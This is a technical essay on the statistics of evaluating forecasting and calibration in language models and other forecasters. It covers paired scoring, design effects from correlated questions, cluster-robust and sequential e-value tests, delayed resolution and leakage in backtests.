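An edge of 0.02 is large under these assumptions. If the forecaster differs from the market by exactly 15 points on every question and always gives the correct probability, the edge is 0.15², or 0.0225. If the forecaster moves 15 points from the market price in the right direction but overshoots the correct probability by about four points, the edge is only 0.01, which takes four times as many questions to detect as an edge of 0.02.

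The numerical results in *Foresight Arena* come from a simulation that uses the names of real AI models only as placeholders, as the results section makes clear, although the introduction presents them as coming from live rounds. The leaderboard therefore provides no evidence about those models, but it illustrates the calculation. With 350 simulated questions per forecaster, the best forecaster had an edge over the market of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, so its lead was not significant.

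Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which the forecaster and the market clearly disagree. This is good advice because, if the forecaster is right, the edge grows with the square of the disagreement, while the standard error grows only in proportion to it. They give a different reason, that the standard error shrinks as the disagreement grows, which is wrong according to their own formula.

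### Why choosing a readout can take more questions than testing one

When 70% of the answers are right, a readout that always states 0.70 has an edge of 0.01 over one that always states 0.80. With b = 0.80, p = 0.70 and q = 0.70, the formula gives about 520 questions to detect this edge. A one-sided test of the 0.80 readout alone detects its overconfidence with about 110.

Comparing the two readouts takes more questions than testing the 0.80 readout because the comparison has to distinguish 70% right answers from 75%, rather than from 80%. Its null hypothesis is that the two readouts score equally well, which is the case if 75% of the answers are right. Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, and the larger variance at 70% and 75% adds a little more.

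Both tests can use the same statistic. The readout that states 0.70 has an edge of −0.01 if 80% of answers are right and +0.01 if 70% are right. To test whether the 0.80 readout is calibrated, the tester should compare the observed edge with −0.01. Comparing it with zero shows which readout is better but is an inefficient test for miscalibration. The logarithmic score gives almost the same comparison, since the two readouts tie when 75.2% of answers are right instead of 75%.

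Someone who only has to pick one of the two readouts does not need a significant difference. With 40 questions, the 0.70 readout gets the better Brier score 69% of the time, the two tie 11% of the time, and the overconfident readout gets the better score 20% of the time. Choosing the readout with the better score is still sensible if switching has no downside.

### What pairing saves

Scoring both readouts on the same questions removes most of the noise, because a lucky or unlucky outcome affects both scores in a similar way. In the example with 0.80 and 0.70, the variance of the difference is 0.0084 per question. If each readout had its own set of questions, the variances of the two scores would add up to 0.109, and each readout would need about 6,750 questions instead of a shared 520. Pairing therefore cuts the number of questions per readout by a factor of 13, without counting any difference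 in difficulty between the two sets.

The saving from pairing is smaller when we compare the accuracy of two models, because they can get different questions right. In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

Kotawala also describes an error that is easy to make in such calculations. Suppose two models are right 65% and 60% of the time, and the correlation between their results is 0.3. In Kotawala's comparison, three common tools, including the free program G*Power, give 736 as the number of questions needed. A user may multiply this by 1 − 0.3 to account for pairing and get 515, but the correct number is 1,028. The 736 accounts for chance variation in only one model's results, whereas the difference between two models varies with both. An unpaired comparison needs about 1,470 questions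 per model, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives nearly the right answer. A study planned with 515 questions would have about 51% power instead of 80%. Kotawala does not claim to know how often this error occurs in published evaluations.

The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues compared models using paired Brier scores on 1,502 questions. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.024 better than the 7-billion-parameter version, with a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.035. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 0.003 better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an interval from 0.011 in Opus's favour to 0.004 in Sonnet's. With an interval that wide, the true difference would have to be about 0.011 for the test to have 80% power. So 1,500 questions are enough to detect a substantial improvement in a weak model, but not the small differences between strong ones.

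These intervals are more useful for judging precision than for ranking the Claude models. The study treats all questions that resolved after June 2025 as new, but it lists later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, the latest being January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those models may have seen some of the answers. The comparison between the two Qwen models avoids this problem because both have an October 2023 cutoff.

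### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers also use proper scoring rules to train forecasting models, rewarding the model according to each forecast's score. All proper rules give the true probability the best expected score, but they penalise errors differently, which matters because training stops long before the forecasts are perfect. Stating 0.59 when the true chance is 50% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0081, and so does stating 0.99 when the true chance is 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty for the second error is almost nine times as large as for the first.

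In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scoring rules on the same 7,076 questions about news events, then tested each version on 965 other questions. The rule called Beta(8,8) in the table mainly penalises errors near 0.5.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
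| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Training with the Beta(8,8) rule improved the Brier score by more than half as much as training with the other two rules, but left most of the calibration error. The Brier scores alone would not have revealed the remaining error.

The difference between the Brier and logarithmic rules is less certain. Turtel and colleagues ran the training three times with each rule. The average ECE was 0.066 for the Brier runs and 0.043 for the logarithmic runs, but one logarithmic run had a higher ECE than one of the Brier runs. The lowest ECE in any run was 0.031, which is about the noise floor for 965 questions with evenly spread confidences. The average Brier scores differed by only 0.001. Even with this many resolved questions, it is still unclear after three runs per rule how much the logarithmic rule improves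 calibration. The other three rules had only one run each.

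## Correlated questions and the effective sample size

All the question counts so far assume independent questions. When questions are correlated, a test can reject a perfectly calibrated readout far too often. As an extreme example, suppose a model answers twenty yes-or-no questions about next year's policies, and every answer will be right if a particular candidate wins the coming election and wrong otherwise. The readout gives each answer a 50% chance of being right, which is the candidate's true chance of winning. The readout is perfectly calibrated, but the model will get either all twenty answers right or none of them. With twenty independent questions, a result that lopsided would occur about twice in a million tests. A two-sided binomial test that rejects calibration when 5 or fewer or 15 or more answers are right will therefore reject this readout every time.

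### The design effect

Let d = y − p be the readout's error on a question, and suppose that all errors have the same variance σ². For a calibrated readout that gives every answer the probability p, σ² is p(1 − p). Questions that share a cause form a cluster, and the intraclass correlation r is the correlation between the errors on two questions in the same cluster:

r = Cov(d₁, d₂) / σ².

It is 1 in the election example and 0 for independent questions. The variance of the total error in a cluster of m questions contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so it equals

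mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey sampling. It shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be for independent questions. If the clusters are equally large and independent of each other, the same factor applies to the whole test set, and the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For example, 100 answers stated at 0.80 in ten clusters of ten, with r = 0.2, have a design effect of 2.8 and count as about 36 independent answers. Detecting ten points of overconfidence then takes about 384 questions instead of 137. A tester who ignores the clusters has too little power and also a false alarm rate of about 24% instead of the nominal 5%, because the share of right answers varies more than the test allows for.

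The problem is worse if one common factor affects all the questions, because the whole test set is then a single cluster, with m equal to n.

| Questions | n_eff if r = 0.01 | n_eff if r = 0.05 | n_eff if r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 12 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 75 | 19 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

If the correlation between questions is r, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, however many questions resolve. With a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in the data, 300 questions provide as much information as about 19 independent ones. At a stated confidence of 0.80, a test on 300 independent questions could detect overconfidence of 7 points, but with this correlation the overconfidence would have to be about 28 points.

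The ceiling exists because the common factor takes only one value during the test. At a stated confidence of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor typically shifts the frequency of right answers by √(0.05 × 0.16), or about nine points, in either direction. With more questions, researchers can measure the shifted frequency more precisely, but they still can't determine whether bad luck or a miscalibrated readout caused the shift. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap requires an effective sample size of 137, so no number of questions is enough if the correlation r is above 1/137, or about 0.007.

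The tests for faults of unknown shape have the same problem. T-Cal multiplies the errors on pairs of questions in the same bin, and relies on these products averaging zero when the readout is calibrated. When the errors are correlated, the products average rσ² instead. At 0.80 with r = 0.05, this is about the same average that a nine-point gap would produce with uncorrelated errors.

A test of the slope in logistic recalibration can avoid the ceiling on effective sample size. If half of the answers have a stated confidence of 0.8 and half 0.2, the test gives the two halves opposite weights. Luck that changes the number of right answers equally in both halves then cancels out, but luck that makes the likely answers wrong and the unlikely ones right does not.

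### Correlated errors and related topics

The effective sample size depends on the correlation between errors, which can be very different from the similarity of the topics. Ten football matches on the same weekend share a topic, but knowing one result barely helps to predict another, so a good readout's errors on them are nearly independent. Questions about soybean exports and a shipping company's share price look unrelated, but one unexpected tariff could decide both.

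The correlation also depends on the model's answers. Suppose that, in the election example, the model answers ten questions as if one candidate will win and ten as if the other will. It then gets exactly ten right whoever wins, and the readout passes the test every time. Consistent answers are usually desirable in a forecaster, but they make its errors more correlated.

A readout can also remove some of the correlation by giving hard questions lower confidence. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how strongly results cluster on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Across 129 AI systems, the median correlation between tasks from the same project was 0.034, and it fell to 0.012 after adjusting for how difficult the tasks were for other systems. Lowering confidence on hard tasks is a similar adjustment, so the readout's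 errors should be less correlated than the right and wrong answers themselves.

Grouping questions by topic can produce a large correlation without a common cause. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.40. The design effect predicted quite well how much scores varied between samples of whole groups. But the extra variation disappeared when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

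### Mutually exclusive questions

Errors can also be negatively correlated, which makes the total more precise. If exactly one of m equally likely statements will turn out to be true, the correlation between any two of them is −1/(m − 1), and the design effect is zero, because the number of true statements is always one.

The gain is smaller when the questions cover only part of the list. If each of the five front-runners in the conclave example has a true chance of 10%, the variance of their total is 0.25, compared with 0.45 for five independent events. The five questions therefore count as nine independent ones.

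This precision helps only in testing the sum of the probabilities. If a readout's probabilities for the complete list add up to 1, the total will match the outcome however badly the readout divides them among the candidates. If they add up to 1.3, the readout is certainly wrong, and a tester can tell before the question resolves.

### Repeated samples

Many studies ask a model the same question several times. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, drew ten answers per question. The answers may differ, but they are all scored against the same outcome, so if the model gives the same answer each time, the ten samples are all right or all wrong. Extra samples help to measure how often the model's answer changes, but they add little evidence about calibration. If the correlation between samples is 0.9, ten samples provide about as much information as 1.1 independent questions.

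Putting the same questions to several models increases the effective sample size only slightly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so in a pooled test the three models would count as about 1.2 independent models. The correlation alone does not support Spiro's conclusion that the models share the same failings and act as "a single oracle with noise", because each model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who both gave the true probability on every question would have perfectly correlated errors without having any failings.

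### Questions from one template or data series

Benchmark designers often produce questions in bulk by filling in templates. GSM-Symbolic, for instance, varies the details of school mathematics problems. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on it and estimated the correlation between variants of the same template at 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems from ten templates then carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. The standard deviation of the model's score was 9.2 percentage points with ten templates and 2.7 with a hundred. Going from five to ten variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

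The effect is even larger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions. It reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between questions built from the same rule, with about 45 questions per rule. The design effect is therefore about 40, which reduces the effective sample size of the whole benchmark to about 130. The 95% interval for a model with 75% accuracy widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

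These figures are for maintenance, mathematics and coding questions. Forecasting benchmarks rarely, if ever, report the correlation between errors on different questions, though some rely heavily on templates. The best-documented example is ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions about the future. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of an early version, in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and unrest. All 3,220 used one of two templates. One asks whether a country will have more events of some type in the 30 days before a given date than its 30-day average over the preceding year, and the other asks whether it will have more than ten times that average.

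Conflicts in different countries may be mostly independent, but a regional war, or a change in how the database counts events, could move many answers together. Suppose that the correlation among the 3,220 conflict questions is only 0.01 and that the other 3,182 questions are completely independent. With clusters of unequal size, the design effect is

1 + r · (Σ m_c² / n − 1),

where m_c is the number of questions in cluster c. It comes to about 17, so the 6,402 questions are worth about 370. A tester who dropped the conflict questions would have an effective sample of 3,182. Giving every question equal weight can therefore be worse than throwing half of them away.

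The current ForecastBench combines "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites with "dataset" questions generated from databases, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes its results. ACLED is still one of the databases, alongside economic statistics and share prices. Each question type now has its own score, and the overall score is the plain average of the two. This limits the influence of any single database but makes the overall score less precise when one type has few resolved questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring code, notes that the human superforecasters on the leaderboard have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions. If all 578 were independent and equally noisy, the equal weighting would reduce the effective sample size to about 205. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a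 firm with forecasting clients of its own, adds that most questions have not resolved yet, and that those that have are mainly dataset questions with short horizons.

The dataset questions can also repeat at different horizons. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes up to eight horizons for them, from one week to ten years. Suppose a model predicts that a share price will be higher both a week and a month from now, with 50% confidence each time. If the price follows a random walk, the errors on the two answers have a correlation of about 0.32, because the first week is part of the month.

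### Shared events and bold forecasters

Questions from different sources can still depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that, in September 2024, forecasts political and economic events of 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. The presidential election in November affects many of the answers. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under a Republican and under a Democratic victory and averages the two. A forecaster that assumes one party will win does worse on average but has a better chance of coming first.

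In their toy model, a hidden fair coin decides whether all the other coins in a series have a 2/3 or a 1/3 probability of heads. One forecaster always states 2/3, another always states 1/3, and the honest one states 1/2, which is correct for someone who has not seen the hidden coin.

| Forecaster | Score per flip if heads are likely | Score per flip if tails are likely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
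| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

These are expected logarithmic scores, where higher is better. The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second in both cases. With 100 flips, it wins the contest only about 4% of the time.

A calibration test that assumes independence is just as misleading here. Any two flips have a correlation of 1/9, so the effective sample size never exceeds nine independent questions, however many flips there are. On 100 flips, the test rejects the honest forecaster about 90% of the time. Each bold forecaster matches the true frequency half the time, and usually passes when it does. A leaderboard of many models is therefore likely to have an overconfident one at the top, whose calibration looks good because it happened to guess the hidden event correctly.

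Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he deliberately structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. A model could still get the same advantage by accident if its training gave it a strong belief about an event that affects many questions.

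Adjusting scores for difficulty does not solve this. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the model's score, using the squared error of the market price as the estimate for market questions. This adjustment removes bad luck that affects every forecaster equally, but not the gain of a forecaster who bet on the outcome that occurred. It also does not help in a calibration test, which compares a readout with the truth rather than with other forecasters.

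As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the resolution dates is not enough. If all the forecasts date from September 2024, the November election can affect both questions resolving in 2025 and those resolving in 2026.

### Forecasts made after earlier answers are known

Forecast errors can be uncorrelated even when the events are dependent. This happens when each forecast is made after the earlier answers are known and the forecaster takes them into account, and it follows from the martingale property. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster who assigns probabilities to events one after another expects to be well calibrated in the long run.

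The argument takes only a few lines. Number the questions in order, and suppose that the forecaster knows the answers to questions 1 to i − 1 before stating p_i. Let H stand for everything known at that moment. The forecast is calibrated given this information if

E(y_i | H) = p_i, and therefore E(d_i | H) = 0.

Take an earlier question j. Its error d_j is part of H, so it acts as a constant when averaging over the outcome of question i:

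E(d_i · d_j) = E(d_j · E(d_i | H)) = 0.

All the covariances disappear, and the variance of the total error is the average of Σ p_i(1 − p_i), as it is for independent questions. With enough questions, the statistic

z = Σ d_i / √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i))

approximately follows a standard normal distribution, almost regardless of how the events depend on each other. Spiegelhalter's test keeps its validity for the same reason, because its weights depend only on the stated probabilities.

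In the coin example, a forecaster that sees each flip before predicting the next starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads. Its forecast moves to 5/9 after one head and 3/5 after two, and soon settles near 2/3 or 1/3. 100 flips test this forecaster nearly as well as 100 independent questions would. If the forecaster has to state all its probabilities before the first flip, the same 100 flips test it about as well as eight independent questions.

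If the twenty election questions resolve one at a time, a good readout gives 50% to the first answer and then 0% or 100% to each of the others. These later answers add nothing to Σ p(1 − p), so the test still has only the evidence of a single question, but it no longer rejects the calibrated readout every time.

The null hypothesis is also stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires the readout to be calibrated given the earlier answers. A readout that ignores those answers can fail even if its probabilities would be right for someone who had not seen them. A language model without access to new information in effect makes all of its forecasts at its training cutoff, so the martingale result does not apply to its readout. For a model that can search the news, the result applies only if the model finds the earlier answers and its readout responds to them.

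Delay also limits the benefit, because an earlier answer helps only if it arrives before the next forecast. ForecastBench collects forecasts on about 500 questions every two weeks, within a 24-hour window. A forecaster therefore cannot use the answer to one question when forecasting another in the same round. If a question takes 90 days to resolve, its answer also arrives too late for the next six rounds.

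Correlation between questions reduces the effective sample size most when all forecasts have the same date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents a benchmark whose first release contains 287 questions, all with a forecast date of July 1, 2026. Many concern company earnings, central bank decisions and official statistics, so one economic surprise in the following weeks could affect a large number of them. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.05, the 287 questions would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Spreading them over twelve dates, with about 24 on each, would raise that number to about 134, provided that the dates are far enough apart for each set to depend on different events. Later releases could do so, because the benchmark's software can generate questions for any past date that its news archive covers.

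When a forecaster updates the probability of an election result every week, ten weekly forecasts do not count as ten resolved questions, because their errors all contain the same final outcome and are therefore correlated. The weekly changes in the probability should average zero given what the forecaster knew before each change. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) builds a calibration test on this property, which also makes the changes uncorrelated.

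### Cluster-robust errors and the cluster bootstrap

When forecasts overlap in time, a tester can still get a valid standard error by treating each cluster as one observation. Let S_c be the sum of the errors in cluster c, and let G be the number of clusters. The cluster-robust standard error of the total is

√( G/(G − 1) · Σ (S_c − S̄)² ),

where S̄ is the average of the cluster sums. The tester does not need to know r, because correlation within a cluster automatically makes the sums more variable. The clusters do have to be independent of each other.

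Suppose a readout gives 0.80 to 40 answers about eight events, five answers for each. The model gets all five right for four of the events, then four, two, none and none for the other four, so 26 answers are right instead of the expected 32. If the tester treats the answers as independent, the shortfall is 2.4 standard errors, and the tester rejects calibration. If the tester instead groups the answers by event, the differences from the expected four right answers are +1 for four events, then 0, −2, −4 and −4. These give a standard error of 6.4 instead of 2.5, so the shortfall is less than one standard error. The two events with no right answers are enough to explain the shortfall, and two out of eight is weak evidence of miscalibration.

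The cluster bootstrap gives a similar result by simulation. The tester draws eight events at random from the eight, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time an event is drawn, all of its questions are included. The tester computes the calibration gap, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as a confidence interval. The method also works for statistics without a simple variance formula, such as the slope.

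Nechepurenko and Shuvalov mention both methods. They estimate that detecting an edge over the market takes about 350 questions if the questions are independent, and they acknowledge that several markets on the same election would violate this assumption. Their design has rounds of seven markets, so even a correlation of 0.1 within rounds would raise the requirement to about 560 questions.

Both methods need many clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the data. With the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors, the false alarm rate of a cluster-robust test is about 8% for ten clusters, 12% for five and 30% for two, even if the clusters are equally large and their sums follow a normal distribution. Raising the limit to the value from Student's t distribution restores the 5% rate. That value is 2.26 for ten clusters, 2.78 for five and 12.7 for two, so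 with two clusters the test can hardly ever reject the null hypothesis.

The bootstrap fails even more visibly with few clusters. Resampling two clusters can produce only three different combinations, and resampling one cluster produces the same sample every time, so the interval has no width. Qiu varied the number of templates that 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from and measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true score.

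| Templates | Interval assuming independence | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 51% | 85% |

For 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the bootstrap interval contained the true score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight software projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. With one project, the interval that ignored clustering contained the true score 83% of the time, because tasks from the same project are only weakly correlated.

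Qiu gets better results by estimating r from other data and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. For single-attempt accuracy, these intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the clustered GSM-Symbolic samples and 94% to 95% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, even with one project. The results of three earlier AI systems were enough to estimate r for a typical new system on SWE-bench Verified, but r ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across systems.

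Forecasters have no comparable estimates of the correlation r to use. If a common factor affects every question, the test set is a single cluster, and the tester cannot estimate r from it. The tester can still report the interval for several assumed values of r. For 100 answers stated at 0.80 on a single date, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points if the errors are independent, 11 points if r is 0.01 and 19 points if r is 0.05.

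## Testing while answers are still arriving

Spreading questions over many dates makes their errors less correlated, but the tester then has to wait for the answers. Suppose a tester posts 20 questions a month, and the delay before each answer arrives follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months. A question posted s months ago then has an answer with probability 1 − e^(−s/12). Adding this up over everything posted in the last T months gives the expected number of resolved questions:

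R(T) = 20 · ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−s/12)) ds = 20 · [T − 12 · (1 − e^(−T/12))].

For T = 12 the bracket equals 12/e, or about 4.4, so only about 88 of the 240 questions have resolved after a year. The last column of the table assumes independent answers, all stated at 0.80, and a two-sided test with 80% power.

| Months | Posted | Resolved | Smallest detectable overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 26 | 24 points |
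| 12 | 240 | 88 | 13 points |
| 24 | 480 | 272 | 7 points |
| 36 | 720 | 492 | 5 points |

With 20 new questions a month and a mean delay of 12 months, the number of pending questions levels off at 240. In the long run the tester gets 20 answers a month, each arriving on average a year after its question was asked. Collecting the 137 answers needed to detect a ten-point gap takes between 15 and 16 months, compared with about seven if every question resolved immediately. Research claims tend to resolve slowly, and with a mean delay of three years, only 36 of the first 240 questions would have resolved by the end of the first year.

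### Why the first answers are a biased sample

The 88 answers are a fair sample only if the delay has nothing to do with whether the model was right. Many forecasting questions violate this condition. For example, "Will X happen by December?" can resolve as yes in March but can't resolve as no until the end of December.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions in January, each with a confidence of 0.60, and 60% of the events happen, so the readout is perfectly calibrated. Half of the questions have a December deadline, and their events are equally likely to happen at any time of the year. The other half resolve on fixed dates spread over the year, such as the dates of scheduled votes. The table shows what the tester can expect at the end of June.

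| Type of question | Posted | Resolved by June | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| December deadline | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Fixed date | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 |

With 75% right answers at a stated confidence of 0.60, the readout looks underconfident by 15 points. In an unbiased sample of 40 answers, a calibrated readout would get 30 or more right only 3.5% of the time, so a one-sided test for underconfidence would reject calibration. By the end of December, all 100 questions have resolved, 60 answers are right, and the apparent underconfidence has disappeared. Posting more questions makes the problem worse because, with 400 questions, the June gap is still 15 points but is almost four standard deviations from zero.

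The bias has the opposite sign when the model answers "no". If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.80 on deadline questions and is right 80% of the time, it is still wrong on every question that resolves before December.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible outcome could be known by the time of scoring. In June this leaves the 25 fixed-date questions, of which 15 are right, the expected number. The rule depends on the scheduled date, not on whether an answer has arrived, so a deadline question that resolves yes in March is still excluded until December. A tester who wants early results therefore has to post questions with short deadlines.

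The alternative is to model the time to resolution. Let F(t) be the share of events that happen by time t, among those that happen before the deadline. If an event has probability p of happening by the deadline, its question resolves yes by time t with probability p · F(t). In June F is 0.5, so the 50 deadline questions should have produced 50 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 15 yes answers, which matches the table. Pending questions also count as evidence under this model, because we know their events have not happened yet.

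The June results provide about 29% as much information as the December results. If the true frequency were 50% instead of 60%, the expected number of yes answers would fall from 15 to 12.5 in June, a drop of 0.77 standard deviations, and from 30 to 25 in December, a drop of 1.44. The number of questions a test needs depends on the square of this drop, and 0.77 squared is about 29% of 1.44 squared. Interpreting the June results also requires assuming a value for F, the share of December's yes answers that arrive by June. If F is 40% but the tester assumes 50%, a calibrated readout will get 12 yes answers in June and appear overconfident by 12 points. Asking the model for separate June and December probabilities avoids this assumption, but the errors on the two answers are then correlated.

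### Checking the results after every answer

Even with an unbiased sample, a tester who checks the results as they arrive and stops the first time they cross the limit will raise too many false alarms. Each check gives a calibrated readout another chance to cross the limit by luck. With a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, a single check has a false alarm rate of 5%. Ten equally spaced checks raise it to 19%, and a hundred raise it to about 37%. If the checks never end, the rate approaches 100%, because the running total of errors will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard deviations by chance.

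A tester who plans ten equally spaced checks can restore the 5% rate by raising the limit to 2.56. Such a plan is hard to keep when nobody knows how fast the answers will arrive. In *Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel use e-values to develop tests that need no such plan. An e-value is computed from the data, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, a tester who rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

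One can read an e-value as the result of a bet against the readout. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes it on each answer at the odds that the stated confidence implies. If the readout states p and the bettor thinks the true probability is r, the bet multiplies the capital by r/p when the answer is right and by (1 − r)/(1 − p) when it is wrong. If the readout is calibrated, the average factor is

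p · (r/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − r)/(1 − p) = r + (1 − r) = 1,

so no choice of r has an expected profit. The capital after n answers is the product of the factors, which is the likelihood ratio from the most powerful test for a specified fault.

The likelihood ratio can also be used to test calibration before all the answers are in. Ville's inequality, a stronger version of Markov's, implies that the capital of someone betting against a calibrated readout has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The tester can therefore check after every answer and reject calibration as soon as the capital reaches that level. This guarantee, called validity under optional stopping, rests on the same martingale property that makes successive forecast errors uncorrelated.

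Suppose answers are stated at 0.80 and the bettor suspects that only 70% are right. Each right answer then multiplies the capital by 0.875, and each wrong one multiplies it by 1.5. If 70% of the answers are right, the capital typically grows by just under 3% per answer and reaches 20 after about 110 answers on average. A tester willing to collect up to about 160 answers has 80% power. The ordinary one-sided test reaches the same power with 109 answers but always requires all of them. With the 160-answer limit, the sequential test stops after about 90 on average when the readout is this overconfident.

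E-values do not correct for a biased sample, so each question still has to enter the test on a date that doesn't depend on its outcome. In the June example, a bettor who suspects that 75% of the answers stated at 0.60 are right would have a capital of about 7 after 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones. After 60 right and 20 wrong, the capital would be about 54, and the tester would wrongly reject a calibrated readout.

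### Power and delayed answers

Arnold and colleagues test forecasts that give a full probability distribution for a quantity such as temperature, rather than a confidence readout. If such forecasts are calibrated, the outcome falls below the forecast's 10% point in 10% of cases, below its 20% point in 20% of cases, and so on. The position of the outcome within the forecast distribution, known as the probability integral transform, is then evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and their e-values are bets against that even distribution.

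The bettor does not know in advance how the forecasts are miscalibrated, so Arnold and colleagues estimate this from earlier outcomes and use the estimate to bet on the next one. In simulations with 360 independent forecasts and a 5% false alarm rate, they compared this method with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which fixes the sample size beforehand. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had more power when the forecasts were too high or too low, while the e-values had more power when the forecast distributions were too wide or too narrow. Overall the power was similar, but only if the tester stopped once the capital was high enough to reject calibration. A tester who looked only at the final capital rejected miscalibrated forecasts less often than the classical tests did.

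That result is good for 360 forecasts but less reassuring for 30. The method places no bets on the first ten outcomes, because an estimate from so few would be unstable. With 30 resolved questions, it would use a third of the data to learn what to bet on. A tester who suspects a specific problem, such as ten points of overconfidence, should bet on it from the first outcome.

Delay causes a further difficulty. Multiplying the factors is valid if each forecast comes after the previous answer. With three-day weather forecasts, however, the forecaster has already issued the next two before the first outcome arrives, so one surprise can affect all three. Arnold and colleagues call the number of steps between forecast and outcome the lag, h. They split the forecasts into h interleaved sequences, so that within each sequence every forecast comes after the previous outcome. They multiply the factors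 within each sequence and average the h products:

e_T = (1/h) · Σ_k Π E_l,

where the product runs over the outcomes l in sequence k. The average of several e-values is again an e-value.

For h above 1, this average is valid at a sample size fixed in advance, but the tester can no longer reject the first time it reaches 20. To stop as soon as a limit is reached, the tester must instead average the highest capital that each sequence has reached so far, and reject when that average is at least 20 · e · ln h. This limit is about 60 for three-day forecasts and about 135 for monthly forecasts with answers a year later. In the monthly case, each of the twelve sequences also grows by only one month's forecasts a year. Independent questions don't need this correction, but a tester who can't rule out common causes does, and will wait a very long time.

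Arnold and colleagues also applied the method to 22 German weather stations. For one-day wind speed forecasts in Schwerin, the capital had passed ten million by the end of 2011. The bias later changed direction, which brought the capital close to zero by the time the data ended in 2014. Over the whole period the two biases nearly cancelled, so the outcomes looked almost evenly distributed. A single test at the end could easily have missed a fault that the sequential test had detected more than two years earlier.

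### Backtesting on past events

Instead of waiting for answers, a tester can ask the model about events that happened after its training cutoff. This backtest gives hundreds of answers in a day, but it is only as reliable as the assumption that the model cannot know or infer the outcomes.

Early-resolution bias can let a forecaster infer the answers to test questions. One example, from Paleka and colleagues, is whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone given this question in a 2025 test of resolved questions can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before 2026. In a dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, of questions resolved by August 2024, the share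 was at least 10%.

Even the smaller of these shares matters when the calibration gap is small, and a 10% share can hide much of a large gap. Suppose a readout gives a probability of 0.80 to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 10% of the test questions are early resolutions that the model always gets right. Overall accuracy rises to 73%, and the number of questions needed to detect the overconfidence doubles from 137 to about 270.

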